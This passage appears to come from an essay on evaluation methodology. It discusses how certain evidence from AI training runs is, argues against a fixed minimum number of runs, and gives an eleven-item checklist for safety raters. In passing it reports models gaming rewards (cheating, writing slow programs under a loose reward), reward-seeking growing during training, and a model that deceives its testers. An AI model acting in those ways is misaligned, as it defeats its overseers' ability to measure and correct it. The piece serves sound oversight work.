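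The narrower claim is that OpenAI's trait-trained model behaves better than its baseline on these tests. The sample for that claim is the test episodes, so its certainty could stay high. A rating that cites the study should therefore state whether it relies on this claim or the broader one.

GRADE also separates the certainty of the evidence from the size of the effect, and safety ratings would benefit from the same separation. The "low" in Anthropic's report describes only the level of risk. Jurkovic and colleagues in effect agreed with that level but found the evidence for it weak. "Low risk, low certainty" would be closer to their view, and readers would react to it differently than to "low risk, high certainty".

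### The case against a fixed minimum

The number of runs needed varies too much for one rule, such as "at least five runs per arm". Such a rule would be easy to write and check, and it would stop developers from presenting a single lucky run as proof that a method works, but it would require more runs than necessary to detect some effects and too few to detect others. Three runs per reward were plenty to show that a loose reward made Zheng and colleagues' models write slow programs, while the bonus in *Why2Speak* would take about 24 runs per arm to detect.

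Some important claims need only one training run. The study of OpenAI's o3 model showed that reward-seeking can grow during reinforcement learning, and a five-run minimum would have excluded that study. Excluding evidence of danger would be more harmful still. A developer whose model deceives its testers could dismiss the result as "only one run", although users will only ever encounter the model which that run produced. Any minimum should therefore apply to reassuring claims about a method and never to warnings.

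A minimum number of runs would also change what developers study. Few can repeat a full frontier training run five times, so most would meet the requirement with small models, which are cheap to train but may behave differently. Others might stop publishing comparisons. Developers would also have little reason to do a sixth run once five were enough to pass, even if the first five gave conflicting results.

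A flexible standard lets the company with the most to gain decide how many runs are enough. Regulators could require a higher number, or set several numbers, but a better remedy is to require disclosure of every run and to set the standard in terms of precision, for example an interval narrow enough to exclude a 2-point increase in cheating. The number of runs needed then depends on how much the developer's results vary between runs. A developer who can't do that many runs can still publish the result, with a lower grade of certainty.

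### What a rater should ask for

A rater who wants to know how much a training result adds to a rating can ask the developer for the following:

1. **The exact claim.** It may concern the released model, the reward, or the next model, and the rater needs to know which before judging the sample.
2. **The number of runs in each arm.** This includes runs that crashed or that the developer excluded, with the reasons.
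3. **The stages repeated.** Three repeats of reinforcement learning from one checkpoint support a claim about that checkpoint.
4. **The score of every run, and the episodes behind each score.** With these the rater can calculate the intervals herself and see whether the runs form clusters.
5. **Everything else that changed.** If the comparison is with last year's model, the list will usually be too long to credit the reward.
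6. **The outcome measure and its grader.** The rater should check that the measure is separate from the reward and that the developer chose it before seeing the results.
7. **An interval that fits the claim.** An average needs a confidence interval and a forecast needs a prediction interval. A claim of "no harm" needs a non-inferiority margin set in advance.
8. **The number of finished candidates tested.** A model that passed after four others failed needs fresh tests.
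9. **The size of the models in the comparison.** If they were much smaller than the released model, the developer should explain why the result carries over.
10. **The redactions.** The rater should learn whether the outside reviewer saw the missing evidence and whether the conclusion depends on it.
11. **The conditions that end the rating.** A new base model, a new reward or a clear gain in capability should each trigger new tests.
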